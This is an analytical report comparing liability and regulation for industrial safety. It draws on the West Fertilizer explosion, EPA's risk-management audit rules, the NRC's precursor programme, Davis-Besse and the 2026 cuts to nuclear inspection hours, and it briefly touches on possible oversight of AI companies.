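*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares liability, the threat of having to pay for harm, with regulation, which requires precautions in advance. Shavell argues that liability works better if companies know more than the regulator about their own risks and what it would cost to reduce them. It is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. In his view, regulation works better if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or if it might escape a lawsuit, perhaps because the harm takes years to appear or nobody can trace it to its source.

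Suppose a precaution costs each plant in an industry $400,000 a year and cuts its annual chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An accident would do $100 million of harm at half the plants and $10 million at the other half. The precaution prevents $1 million of expected harm a year at each of the more dangerous plants, but only $100,000 at each of the others, where it isn't worth buying.

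| Policy | Which plants take the precaution | Average net gain per plant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, and every company can pay in full | The dangerous half | $300,000 |
| The same rule for every plant | All | $150,000 |
| Liability, but each company has only $10 million | None | $0 |

In the last row, the owner of a dangerous plant can't lose more than $10 million, so the precaution saves the owner only $100,000 a year in expected payments. A small chance of being sued has a similar effect. If victims succeed in only a quarter of cases, the precaution would save even a company that could pay in full only $250,000 a year, so the company would not spend $400,000 on it.

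The rule in the middle row wastes money at the safer plants because the regulator can't tell them from the more dangerous ones. An audit that reliably sorted the plants would raise the gain to $300,000, so the regulator could justify spending up to $150,000 per plant each year on auditing. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that combining liability and regulation is generally best. The regulator can set a lower minimum than it would without liability, and liability then induces the more dangerous companies to exceed that minimum, if they have enough to lose.

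Insurance can fill some of the gap if the insurer inspects the plant and charges a careless owner more. But a company with few assets has little reason to buy much cover unless the law requires it.

### West, Texas, 2013

West Fertilizer was a small company in the town of West, Texas, that kept tens of tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser in wooden bins inside a wooden building. The building caught fire on the evening of 17 April 2013, and about 20 minutes later some of the fertiliser exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them firefighters and others who had come to help, and injured more than 260. The Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) examined the explosion and the oversight before it.

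OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985, when it fined the company $30 over its storage of ammonia, a toxic gas the company also sold. EPA last inspected it in 2006 and checked the company's risk management plan, which covered ammonia but not ammonium nitrate, because ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list of regulated substances. Federal transport officials later fined the company for having no security plan for moving ammonia. The Texas state chemist's office did inspect the ammonium nitrate, but it checked labelling, quality and security against theft, not fire safety.

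More frequent visits of the same kind would have done little good, because they had almost no chance of detecting this hazard. OSHA had a rule on storing ammonium nitrate, but it was in a standard on explosives and blasting agents, and many in the fertiliser business did not realise that it applied to them. The rule also allowed wooden bins if the wood was protected from soaking up the chemical.

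Waiting for a warning before inspecting would not have worked any better. State environmental inspectors came to the site in 2006 because a neighbour complained about the smell of ammonia, but ammonium nitrate stored in a bin gives off no smell that a neighbour would report.

Liability could not have had much effect either. The company had $1 million of liability insurance, and the explosion did well over $100 million of damage. An earlier insurer had inspected the site and dropped the company for not fixing the problems it found. The insurer at the time of the explosion appears not to have inspected the site for safety. The company fits Shavell's case of a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes, and his assumption that companies know their own risks also looks doubtful here.

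After the explosion, OSHA cited the company for 24 violations and proposed fines of $118,300. The Board took almost three years to finish its report. It did not establish what started the fire, and federal arson investigators later concluded that someone had set it deliberately. The way the company stored the fertiliser still helped turn the fire into an explosion. The Board found 19 other sites in Texas that kept more than 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home. It recommended that EPA add ammonium nitrate to its list, but EPA left it off when it revised the programme in 2017 and 2024.

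### An audit triggered by an accident

President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety a few months after the explosion, which led to EPA's 2017 revision. The revision combined the two approaches by making an accident trigger a broad audit of how a company manages its hazards. Since 1996, most companies in the Risk Management Program had audited themselves every three years. Now a company that had a reportable accident would have to bring in a third party for its next audit. The first Trump administration rescinded this requirement in 2019, before any company had to comply. EPA restored it in 2024 and gave companies until 10 May 2027 to comply.

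A reportable accident is a release of a listed chemical that causes death, injury or significant property damage on site, or certain kinds of harm off site, including an evacuation. Ammonium nitrate isn't listed, so an explosion like the one in West, Texas, would not by itself trigger an audit.

The 2024 rule lets the company choose and pay its auditor, but sets conditions:

- The lead auditor must be independent of the company and have experience with that type of plant. Company employees may still join the team.
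- The auditor may not benefit financially from the result, apart from the fee.
- The auditing firm's staff on the project may not take a job with the company for two years after the final report.
- Within 90 days of receiving the report, the company must decide how to respond to each finding. A senior officer must certify the response, knowing that a false statement can lead to prison.
- The company must send its response to the audit committee of its board of directors, or to an equivalent person or body.

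The rule also lets EPA, or a state agency that runs the programme, order an audit if a site has conditions that could lead to a release. This is the only trigger in the rule that could bring in an independent auditor before a site's first accident.

In February 2026, EPA proposed two alternatives. The first would rescind the third-party audit requirement. The second would limit it to sites with two reportable accidents in five years, and end it ten years after it took effect. The second would also drop the report to the board and the two-year ban on auditors taking a job with the company. Both would remove the agencies' power to order an audit before an accident. EPA says it still agrees with the idea behind that power, but that the rule left companies uncertain because it never defined the "conditions".

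EPA's main argument is that accidents are falling without the audits. Companies reported 147 accidents among 12,396 registered sites in 2014 and 81 among 11,510 in 2023, a drop from one for every 84 sites to one for every 142. EPA also says that it has no figures showing that third-party audits improve compliance, that it doesn't know whether there are enough qualified auditors, and that a bad audit could divert staff from more serious problems. Since 65 percent of sites with an accident had no other within ten years, EPA thinks an audit after every accident would often be wasted.

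The fall in accidents is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether audits would reduce them further. No site has yet had to commission an audit under the programme, so the data EPA finds missing could not exist. The figures on repeat accidents could also be a reason to examine closely any site that has had one accident. The expense is also modest. EPA estimates that fully repealing the audits would save companies $7.5 million a year, about 3 percent of the gross savings from its whole proposal. At the 2023 accident rate, that is roughly $90,000 per accident.

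EPA itself made the best argument for the stricter rule in 2024, when it wrote that communities should not have to suffer a second accident before an objective outsider checks the plant. The agency says it still agrees, and that some companies' own audits are inadequate. The Chemical Safety Board called the 2026 proposal "a significant step backwards", according to WTOP News. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, a staff member recalls EPA officials repeatedly asking for proof that the 2024 rule should stay, although the agency had already made that case when it wrote the rule.

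The narrower option is partly meant to produce better evidence. EPA would collect data for ten years and compare each site's accidents before and after its audit. This comparison would probably make the audits look more effective than they are. A site qualifies by having an unusually bad five years, and some of those sites were just unlucky, so the group would average fewer accidents afterwards even if the audits did nothing. The sample would also be small, since only 57 sites had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023. EPA would learn more by auditing a random half of the sites with a single accident and comparing them with the other half.

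EPA had not issued a final rule by August 2026. That month, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reported about 31,000 public comments and forecast a decision late in the year. Another law firm, Sidley, expects more lawsuits. Most of those over earlier versions are pending but dormant, according to its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). The 2024 rule and its May 2027 deadline stand until EPA finishes. If the agency chose the narrower option at the end of 2026, the requirement would start at the end of 2029, 34 years after EPA first raised the idea of third-party audits, and expire in 2039.

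## Programmes that search operating records for near misses

EPA never defined the "conditions" that would let officials order an audit before a chemical plant's first accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a numerical definition for reactors. Its staff estimate how likely an event was to end in damage to the reactor core, and log it as a precursor if the probability is high enough.

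In 1978, a committee reviewing the first big study of reactor risk advised the NRC to make more use of operating records and to analyse precursors as they appeared. This became urgent in March 1979, when about a third of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that year.

### How an event becomes a precursor

The programme's central measure is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event would have led to core damage given what had already gone wrong. If the operator at the invented chemical plant succeeds ten times out of eleven, the equivalent figure for the August near miss is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

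Plants often discover broken equipment during a test, before it is needed. The NRC then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole time the equipment was out of action. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page gives the same scale for both measures.

| Probability of core damage | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in a million | Precursor |
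| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC must report to Congress |

The NRC sometimes uses a higher minimum threshold for an event that disturbs a running reactor, such as an emergency shutdown. It calculates the probability of core damage if that plant permanently lost its normal cooling, and uses the result as the threshold if it is above one in a million. This keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

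The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps. Companies must report certain events, including failures of safety equipment. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, compare each report with a list of criteria and screen out about 85 percent. NRC analysts review the rest and, where a simple estimate isn't enough, adjust a computer model of the plant to reflect what failed. The model calculates how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too, allowing for what operators might have done to recover. A second analyst checks the work, and the company has 30 days to comment on any event that exceeds the threshold.

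Analysts also look for equipment outages that overlapped. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test and turns out not to have worked since the previous test. During that month, mechanics had the plant's only other generator out of service for five days. Each outage might look minor in its own report, but for those five days the plant had no working emergency generator. The NRC ordinarily grades inspection findings one company mistake at a time, so it can miss such a combination.

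Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011), in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, give the arithmetic for an early case at Dresden 1 in Illinois. Three of the four sensors that should have shut down the reactor at a low water level had failed, and the condition lasted 360 hours. Analysts expected the kind of feedwater loss that would have made this dangerous 0.56 times a year, so its probability over 360 hours was 0.56 × 360/8,760, or 0.023. Core damage would then follow if the operator missed the falling water level (probability 0.005), or if the operator noticed it but the emergency condenser failed to cool the core (0.995 × 0.005). The overall probability was

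0.023 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005) = 0.00023,

or about 1 in 4,400, which would make it an important precursor on today's scale. The figure for operator error is generic, though, and the result depends heavily on it. If operators missed the falling level one time in 20 instead of one in 200, the answer would be about 0.0013, high enough for a significant precursor.

On 21 March 2024, several things went wrong at Waterford, a nuclear plant in Louisiana, without the event reaching the threshold. A main transformer caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also wrecked a second transformer, which cut part of the safety equipment off from the grid, and a diesel generator took over. Then the feedwater valves stopped adjusting automatically, so too much water flowed in and the reactor cooled. The falling pressure set off an emergency injection signal, but the pressure recovered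 before the pumps injected anything. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire.

The company filed its report in May, and the first screening did not rule the event out. An analyst searched other reports for overlapping faults, found none, and modelled a shutdown with the second transformer lost. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the conditional core damage probability was 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold for such events is 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor.

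Four months later, South Texas 1 lost its outside power supply. The NRC calculated a probability of 4 in a million and logged the event, because the threshold is lower at that plant. A count of precursors can therefore include one event and leave out a more dangerous one.

### Ten precursors in 2024

The NRC received 165 event reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141 and left 24 for analysis, of which 16 were below the threshold. The other eight produced nine precursors, because one report covered both reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania. The tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a diesel generator at Waterford that had failed a 24-hour test in October. The company had issued no event report about the failure.

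Eight of the ten events were latent failures, and the NRC calculated that each of these had lasted at least three months. A fault in the ventilation control for a generator room at Catawba in South Carolina lasted 274 days, and a problem with a relief valve at South Texas 1 lasted a year. Six of the ten events involved emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment. None of the ten damaged a reactor core, so a regulator that investigated only after core damage would not have investigated any of them.

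If the company's own mistake caused the fault behind a precursor, the NRC grades the mistake on the same probability scale, and a grade of one in a million or more can lead to an extra inspection. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that five of 95 reactors needed an extra inspection and none needed anything stricter. At Hope Creek 1 in New Jersey, for example, the company had failed to find and stop water getting into a diesel generator's oil system.

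The precursor programme also covers faults that the company did not cause. When a generator failed at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC found only a minor violation, which it could not directly connect to the failure, so there was no inspection finding to grade. The programme's analysts calculated that the failure had raised the probability of core damage by 10 in a million at one reactor and 5 in a million at the other. About half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from the programme's own analyses rather than from graded findings.

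There were 74 precursors in those ten years, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Judging by the precursor formula, a regulator can learn much more from about seven precursors a year than from another year without a meltdown. The NRC found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate, although precursors became less frequent at boiling-water reactors, one of the two main types. It took the lack of a rising trend as a sign that its oversight and the companies' risk management were working.

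That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance alone would produce ten or more in about one year in five, so a real increase could continue for some time before a statistical test detected it. The count also gives every precursor the same weight, although two of the 74, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk.

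Diesel generators may deserve more attention than the overall trend suggests. They accounted for 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the programme's three-year record, set in 1990–1992. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Operating Experience* concluded that the agency uses past events effectively when it inspects these generators, but should update its guidance and assess how well its operating-experience programme works.

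On 16 June 2026, the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and announced its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026), which must include any significant precursor. The report to Congress lists no events at commercial nuclear plants for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, so the NRC had not rated any reactor event from that year at 1 in 1,000 or above.

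### Taking the method offshore

The method works for reactors because companies have to report events, the NRC has a credible risk model for each plant, and the plants are fairly similar. Similarity matters because safety equipment at any one reactor rarely fails, so analysts need to pool experience from many reactors to estimate failure rates. Cooke and colleagues estimate that this takes several hundred plant-years of experience. The NRC began with simple diagrams for two types of reactor and by 2011 had 78 models covering 104 reactors. By then the programme took about one person-year of work annually, down from five at the start.

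Cooke and colleagues wanted to try the method on offshore drilling. They sent their paper to the staff of the commission investigating Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. They proposed starting with a simple diagram of how a well gets out of control. Drillers hold back oil and gas with heavy mud, steel casing, cement and plugs. If one of these barriers fails, the crew may find the problem through a test in time to repair it. If they don't, the blowout preventer, a set of heavy valves, should seal the well. The regulator would place each reported failure on the diagram and estimate how likely it was to lead to a major escape of oil or gas.

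Records of earlier blowouts already showed a weakness in cementing. Of 126 offshore blowouts between 1971 and 2006, none came close to Deepwater Horizon in severity. In 83 of them, the flow stopped because sediment blocked the well or the gas ran out, so those crews escaped partly because of geology. Cement problems were a factor in 26 percent of blowouts up to 1991 and in 46 percent from 1992 onwards. When BP investigated Deepwater Horizon, the first of its eight main findings was that the cement had failed to hold back the oil and gas. Cement is easier to pick out with hindsight, and its share grew partly because other things improved. Still, a regulator that routinely ranked precursors would have had good reason to look harder at cement before 2010.

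Offshore drilling only partly met the method's requirements. It had enough sites, with about 3,400 active platforms and 6,500 leases, but the sites and the companies running them varied more than in the nuclear industry. The companies mostly described their hazards in words, so the regulator had few numerical models to build on. Reporting was also slower than for reactors, whose operators sent in reports when something happened. Offshore companies kept many of their test results on site for an inspector to read at the annual visit. However, a 2006 rule required them to report fires, losses of well control and damaged safety systems within 15 days. Cooke and colleagues thought the rule was enough to start with, although the regulator might have to extend it to cover every step in its diagrams.

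Resources for the Future, the research institute that published the paper, also wanted numerical limits for tolerable and unacceptable risk. That seems ambitious for an industry without good models, because a figure as uncertain as the one for Dresden could fall on either side of a limit. A rough ranking would be easier to defend. The offshore regulator's existing severity index counted injuries and property damage, so a worker's fall could count for more than a badly cemented well. Even a crude diagram would correct that. Such a diagram might also suit AI, which has few developers and no agreed model of how its accidents would happen.

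Some of the data the proposal needed are now available. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* include annual reports on offshore well control equipment and production safety systems, and a December 2025 report on one type of safety valve. The Bureau is a statistical agency and doesn't inspect or fine platforms, which may make companies more willing to report failures to it. Someone still has to work out how much each type of failure raises the chance of a blowout.

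### Events that nobody reports

People may not report a near miss if they expect punishment. Offshore inspectors used company logs to cite companies for violations. Cooke and colleagues warned that this discouraged people from reporting broken safety equipment they had found by chance, and suggested using inspections mainly to check that companies' reporting systems worked.

Staff may also fail to see how a small event relates to a disaster. In *Spotting the Hidden Signals to prevent Major Accidents*, Turnbull and Goodall (2024) therefore advise regulators to tell companies exactly which near misses to report. Turnbull is a director at Australia's offshore regulator and Goodall is a safety adviser. They note that some regulators check company reports against insurance claims. They also recommend that regulators publish a policy on how they will treat people who report, as Australia's aviation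 regulator has done. A regulator can't promise in such a policy that nobody will be punished, because it still has to act on serious violations.

The NRC can compare company reports with what its own inspectors find. Eight of the 2024 precursors came from graded inspection findings, and seven of those eight also had an event report. Inspectors can learn about a fault from the company's report, so the two sources are not independent, and this overlap is not a reliable estimate of the share of precursors that companies report. The figures also leave out faults that both the company and the inspectors missed.

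The number of reports is also hard to interpret. Turnbull and Goodall point out that a company that sends in many reports may have a good reporting culture rather than poor safety, and one that sends in few may be missing or hiding its problems. A regulator that ranked companies by the number of reports could penalize the most careful ones.

It helps to look separately at events that are hard to conceal, such as reactor shutdowns. The South Texas site had one recorded precursor before 2024, in 1993, and then three in 2024 alone. Two of the three were automatic shutdowns, so more diligent reporting can't explain them. The site's second reactor was also among the five that needed an extra inspection for 2025, because inadequate maintenance instructions had led to several component failures. Smaller faults are easier to leave out of the record, so a site that reports unusually few may need a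 visit as much as one that reports many.

Regulators can overlook an event even after it has been reported. A medical event at a Kansas City hospital in fiscal year 2023 belonged in the NRC's report to Congress, but staff did not identify it as a candidate until July 2025. The agency attributed the delay to an oversight and now plans to review its database more often.

The programme has most trouble with faults that no one recognises as reportable. Companies don't usually file a report when one of several parallel sets of safety equipment fails, so analysts may learn of only one of two faults that were dangerous together. They fill some of these gaps by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional risk specialists. Most of the plant models also leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to rely on separate studies of these, some of them from the 1990s. The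 screening criteria let reviewers select any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, but only if someone has reported it. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list is the damage at Davis-Besse, which it rated at 6 in 1,000. The NRC could make that rating only after the corrosion was discovered in 2002.

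## Scheduled inspection by government inspectors

The NRC receives event reports only when someone recognises a fault, so it also sends its own inspectors to every US nuclear power plant, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Since April 2000 they have worked under the Reactor Oversight Process, probably the most developed system of scheduled inspection in any high-hazard industry. It sets out what inspectors examine at every plant, how they grade what they find and what happens next. In March 2026 the Commission voted to cut the hours inspectors spend on it by more than a third.

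### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They walk through the buildings, watch the control room, respond when something breaks, and read the problem reports that the company's staff write, which can number several thousand a year. Regional offices send specialists for subjects such as engineering and security. Plant owners and other nuclear businesses pay for most of the NRC's work through fees but don't choose their inspectors. The fees covered about 87 percent of the agency's budget in fiscal 2004, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). One draft bill in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

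Every plant gets the same minimum set of inspections, called the baseline programme. It covers seven areas: preventing events that disturb the reactor, keeping emergency equipment ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, planning for emergencies, protecting workers from radiation, protecting the public from radiation, and security. Written procedures for each area set a budget of hours and a range of samples. The fire protection procedure, for example, used to require 16 to 24 samples. Inspectors choose the samples largely by risk, so equipment that seems unimportant to safety gets little attention. They used to aim for the middle of each range, but since July 2025 they have aimed for the minimum.

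The baseline programme took about 2,165 hours of direct inspection per site a year in 2000 and about 2,000 before the recent cuts, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the staff's case for the cuts by the NRC's executive director, Michael King. The total peaked near 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012, according to *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*. Two thousand hours is roughly what one person works in a year, so even before the cuts inspectors could examine only a small part of a plant.

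An inspector who finds a problem first decides whether it is more than minor. The company must fix a minor problem, but the inspector normally leaves it out of the public report. Anything more serious gets a colour. Green means very low safety significance, white means low, and yellow and red mean progressively higher significance. If a fault could contribute to core damage, its colour depends mainly on how much it raised the probability of that damage. The company also reports performance indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns and coolant leakage, which get colours in the same way.

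The NRC then looks up the plant's results in a table called the Action Matrix. If they are all green, the plant gets only the baseline programme. A white result normally brings an extra inspection to check that the company has found and fixed the cause. Several white results, or a yellow or red one, bring larger inspections and involve more senior officials. In the table's most serious category, the NRC does not let the plant run. By 2004 it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where inspectors discovered in 1987 that control room staff were sleeping on duty.

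The NRC adopted this system because people saw its previous method of rating plants as inconsistent and subjective. A fixed table makes the NRC's response more predictable, but it can't trigger action on a problem that nobody has recognised or that inspectors have dismissed as minor.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, owned at the time by FirstEnergy. Its reactor sits in a steel vessel with an 80-ton lid more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes pass through the lid, most of them for the rods that control the reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel if the acid stays wet.

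In early March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling, workers were repairing a cracked tube when it tipped sideways. Acid leaking through the crack had dissolved the steel that held the tube in place, leaving a hole the size of a pineapple. The hole went through the lid to a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed to hold the pressure, and the lining had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and a meltdown would have been likely if the emergency systems had then failed. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months before the lid gave way.

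The corrosion had gone on for at least four years and had left signs. The table draws on GAO and on the report of the NRC's own inquiry, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

| Sign | What people saw | How they explained or handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaking from an unknown place | At most 0.06 gallons a minute before mid-1998, and 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute |
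| Boric acid on the air coolers | Workers cleaned the coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | Cleaning became routine maintenance |
| Clogged filters on the radiation monitors | Filters that used to last a month sometimes lasted a day | Staff changed filters more often and moved the sampling points |
| Rust in those filters | A laboratory concluded in 1999 that it probably came from a very small steam leak | The company planned a thorough search at the next refuelling, but seems to have made only routine checks |
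| Rust-coloured acid on the lid | In spring 2000, about 15 gallons of dried deposits had collected around the rim | The company blamed joints above the lid and assumed that dry acid was harmless |

The NRC task force concluded that the resident inspectors had nearly all the information needed to work out that the tubes were leaking: years of unexplained leakage, steel corroding somewhere in the building, and acid on the lid at three refuellings in a row. Nobody put the facts together, and each sign had a plausible explanation, although some of the explanations were weak. The company kept blaming the joints above the lid even though its own 1999 inspection had found none of them leaking.

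The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits on the lid in spring 2000, but did not follow them up or tell his supervisor. He had reviewed the company's corrosion programme favourably the year before and trusted it to deal with them. A FirstEnergy official told investigators that he had shown one of the resident inspectors a report with photographs of the rust-coloured acid. The inspector did not remember this, and told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant anyway. Regional staff often discussed the leakage and the filters at their daily meeting, but senior managers took in little of it, and the information never reached a specialist who might have understood it.

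The NRC knew more about boric acid corrosion than its inspectors did. Tests had shown that wet boric acid could corrode about four inches of steel a year, and that the leak responsible could be too small for a plant's instruments to measure. FirstEnergy later estimated that the worst tube had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the NRC's limit. But the regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling did not know about the NRC's own bulletins on the subject.

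These were mostly failures to interpret what people had seen. There were also failures to look:

- NRC specialists examined welds and bolts around the lid during the 1998 and 2000 refuellings. In 2000 one of them was there in the same week that the company filmed piles of acid on top of it. He did not recall seeing any acid on the lid.
- The NRC had an inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion, but it was optional. Inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. According to the task force, the NRC cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use, six months before workers found the hole.
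- Two and a half years passed between inspections of how the company dealt with its own problems. In 2001 the inspectors chose cases from one-line summaries, and passed over the one about acid on the lid.
- In 1998, acid had completely dissolved one of the nuts on another valve at the plant and most of a second. The NRC cited the company but never checked how well its remedies were working.

The company did not look closely either. Its staff could see the lid only through holes of about five by seven inches, and managers put off cutting larger ones for over a decade, mainly because of the cost. Workers washed the lid in 2000 but left acid near the centre. The company's quality auditors read the paperwork and praised the cleaning without looking at the lid or the video.

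The plant's reputation made this worse. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout the years of corrosion, and Davis-Besse received only green ratings after the NRC introduced its colour-coded system. Regional managers were busy with plants they considered worse, and for much of the time they had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse. The new process also kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so the leakage no longer appeared in them. The leakage indicator would have turned white in 1999, when the rate reached 0.8 gallons a minute, but the rate had fallen back into the green range by the time the NRC introduced the indicator.

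The NRC had one more chance to find the hole in late 2001. Inspectors at another plant had found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. They believed the order required firm evidence of a leak, which they could hardly get while the reactor was running. They estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a tube would fail and a 1 in 370 chance that a failure would damage the core, or about 1 in 18,500 a year for both. Even this estimate, in which GAO's consultants found serious flaws, exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted. It left out the hole, which nobody knew about. The NRC later rated the risk at 6 in 1,000, more than a hundred times higher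 than the estimate.

More inspection hours would have helped with the failures to look, but not much with the others, because the resident inspectors were already there every day. As an invented example, suppose inspectors see 90 percent of the signs of a defect, understand one in ten of those, and pass on half of what they understand. The regulator then acts on 4.5 percent of the signs. If inspectors saw every sign, this would rise only to 5 percent, but if they instead understood half of what they saw, it would rise to 22.5 percent. This pattern fits what happened at Davis-Besse, where the main shortage was of people who knew what red acid meant.

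Afterwards the NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors better on corrosion. GAO thought these changes made another hole in a lid unlikely, but worried about unfamiliar problems. It wanted the NRC to find a way to spot early signs that a company was becoming careless about safety. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in how companies manage their plants.

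### The 2026 cuts

The ADVANCE Act, passed by Congress in 2024, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make its inspections more efficient. A 2025 executive order went further and directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. NRC staff proposed the following changes for a typical site.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
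| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, event follow-up, and how the company handles its own problems | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

That is a cut of 38 percent, which includes earlier changes from 2025 and security cuts that the commissioners approved separately in April. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners accepted the main proposal on 25 March with two important amendments. The staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection of how each company finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with two inspectors instead of four, and every three years instead of every two. They also moved the engineering team inspection from every year to every three years.

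Engineering inspections used to average 280 hours a year at each site, and the staff had proposed 175. Doing the 175-hour version every three years lowers the average to about 58 hours, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC staff slides. That is nearly 80 percent below the old level. If everything else in the staff's table stayed the same, the two amendments would bring the total to about 1,160 hours, a cut of 42 percent, although the NRC still gives the cut as 38 percent.

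The case for the cuts starts with the safety record. King reports that precursors have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000 and emergency shutdowns by roughly half. The average number of findings worse than green per year has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before, while baseline hours fell by only 7 percent over the same period. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that several areas took a lot of inspectors' time and produced very few findings or safety benefits. The two resident inspectors stay. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) that the agency and the industry can now concentrate on what matters most.

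Some of this is persuasive, because several procedures overlapped and inspectors told the staff that some of the work was not worth the time. But the improvement happened while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so it can't show that 1,200 would have been enough. King attributes it partly to better maintenance and added equipment, and accepts that these trends can't be used to calculate how many inspection hours are needed. The NRC's precursor programme also found no significant trend over the ten years to 2024, so much of the fall in precursors probably happened before that period.

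The staff acknowledged that without large team inspections "some latent issues may be missed", and that inspectors may take longer to notice the early causes of declining safety. The official who signed for Region III, the office that oversaw Davis-Besse, formally disagreed. The proposal also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, based on inspectors' survey answers and the industry's performance.

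Crowell voted for most of the package but wanted the engineering inspection to stay annual, at least until the NRC had reviewed how well the new version worked. He also recalled that investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had faulted the agency for concentrating on licensing new plants at the expense of those already running. The NRC is again moving staff from oversight to licensing. Weaver, who proposed the three-year interval, wrote in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* that engineering inspections find hidden weaknesses in design before these become serious, but that they take a lot of work from the NRC and the companies. With three years between inspections instead of one, a defect that only these inspections would reveal stays hidden three times as long on average.

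Outside critics worry more about independence. Nilsen's CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency*, said the plan could let the industry police itself more. The clearest example is security. The NRC has run mock attacks on nuclear plants every three years to test their guards, but by 2028 companies will run the drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected that Congress had required these tests after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

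### Do few findings mean that an inspection is unnecessary?

The staff counted the findings each procedure produced per hour and looked most closely at the procedures that produced few. King acknowledges that an inspection can be useful even when it finds nothing, but the count still influenced what the staff cut.

A procedure can produce few findings because little is wrong or because inspectors miss most of what is wrong. If inspectors find one defect, the result looks the same whether the plant has one or ten. If there are ten, the procedure is a poor use of time as it stands, but the NRC should replace it with a better one instead of inspecting less. The old boric acid procedure is an extreme example. It could hardly have produced many findings, because inspectors almost never used it.

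Companies may also keep things in order because they know that someone will check. Crowell quotes an adage that the NRC teaches new inspectors, "expect what you inspect". If it is true, some of the areas with the cleanest records owe them to the inspections and will get worse once inspectors stop coming, though the decline might take years to show up.

The number of findings also depends on what inspectors count. In 2013 the NRC's four regions differed widely in how many green findings they recorded, and the total began to fall in 2015 after the agency trained inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently. Findings reached a low in 2020, presumably because the pandemic disrupted inspections and not because plants had become safer, and rose again afterwards.

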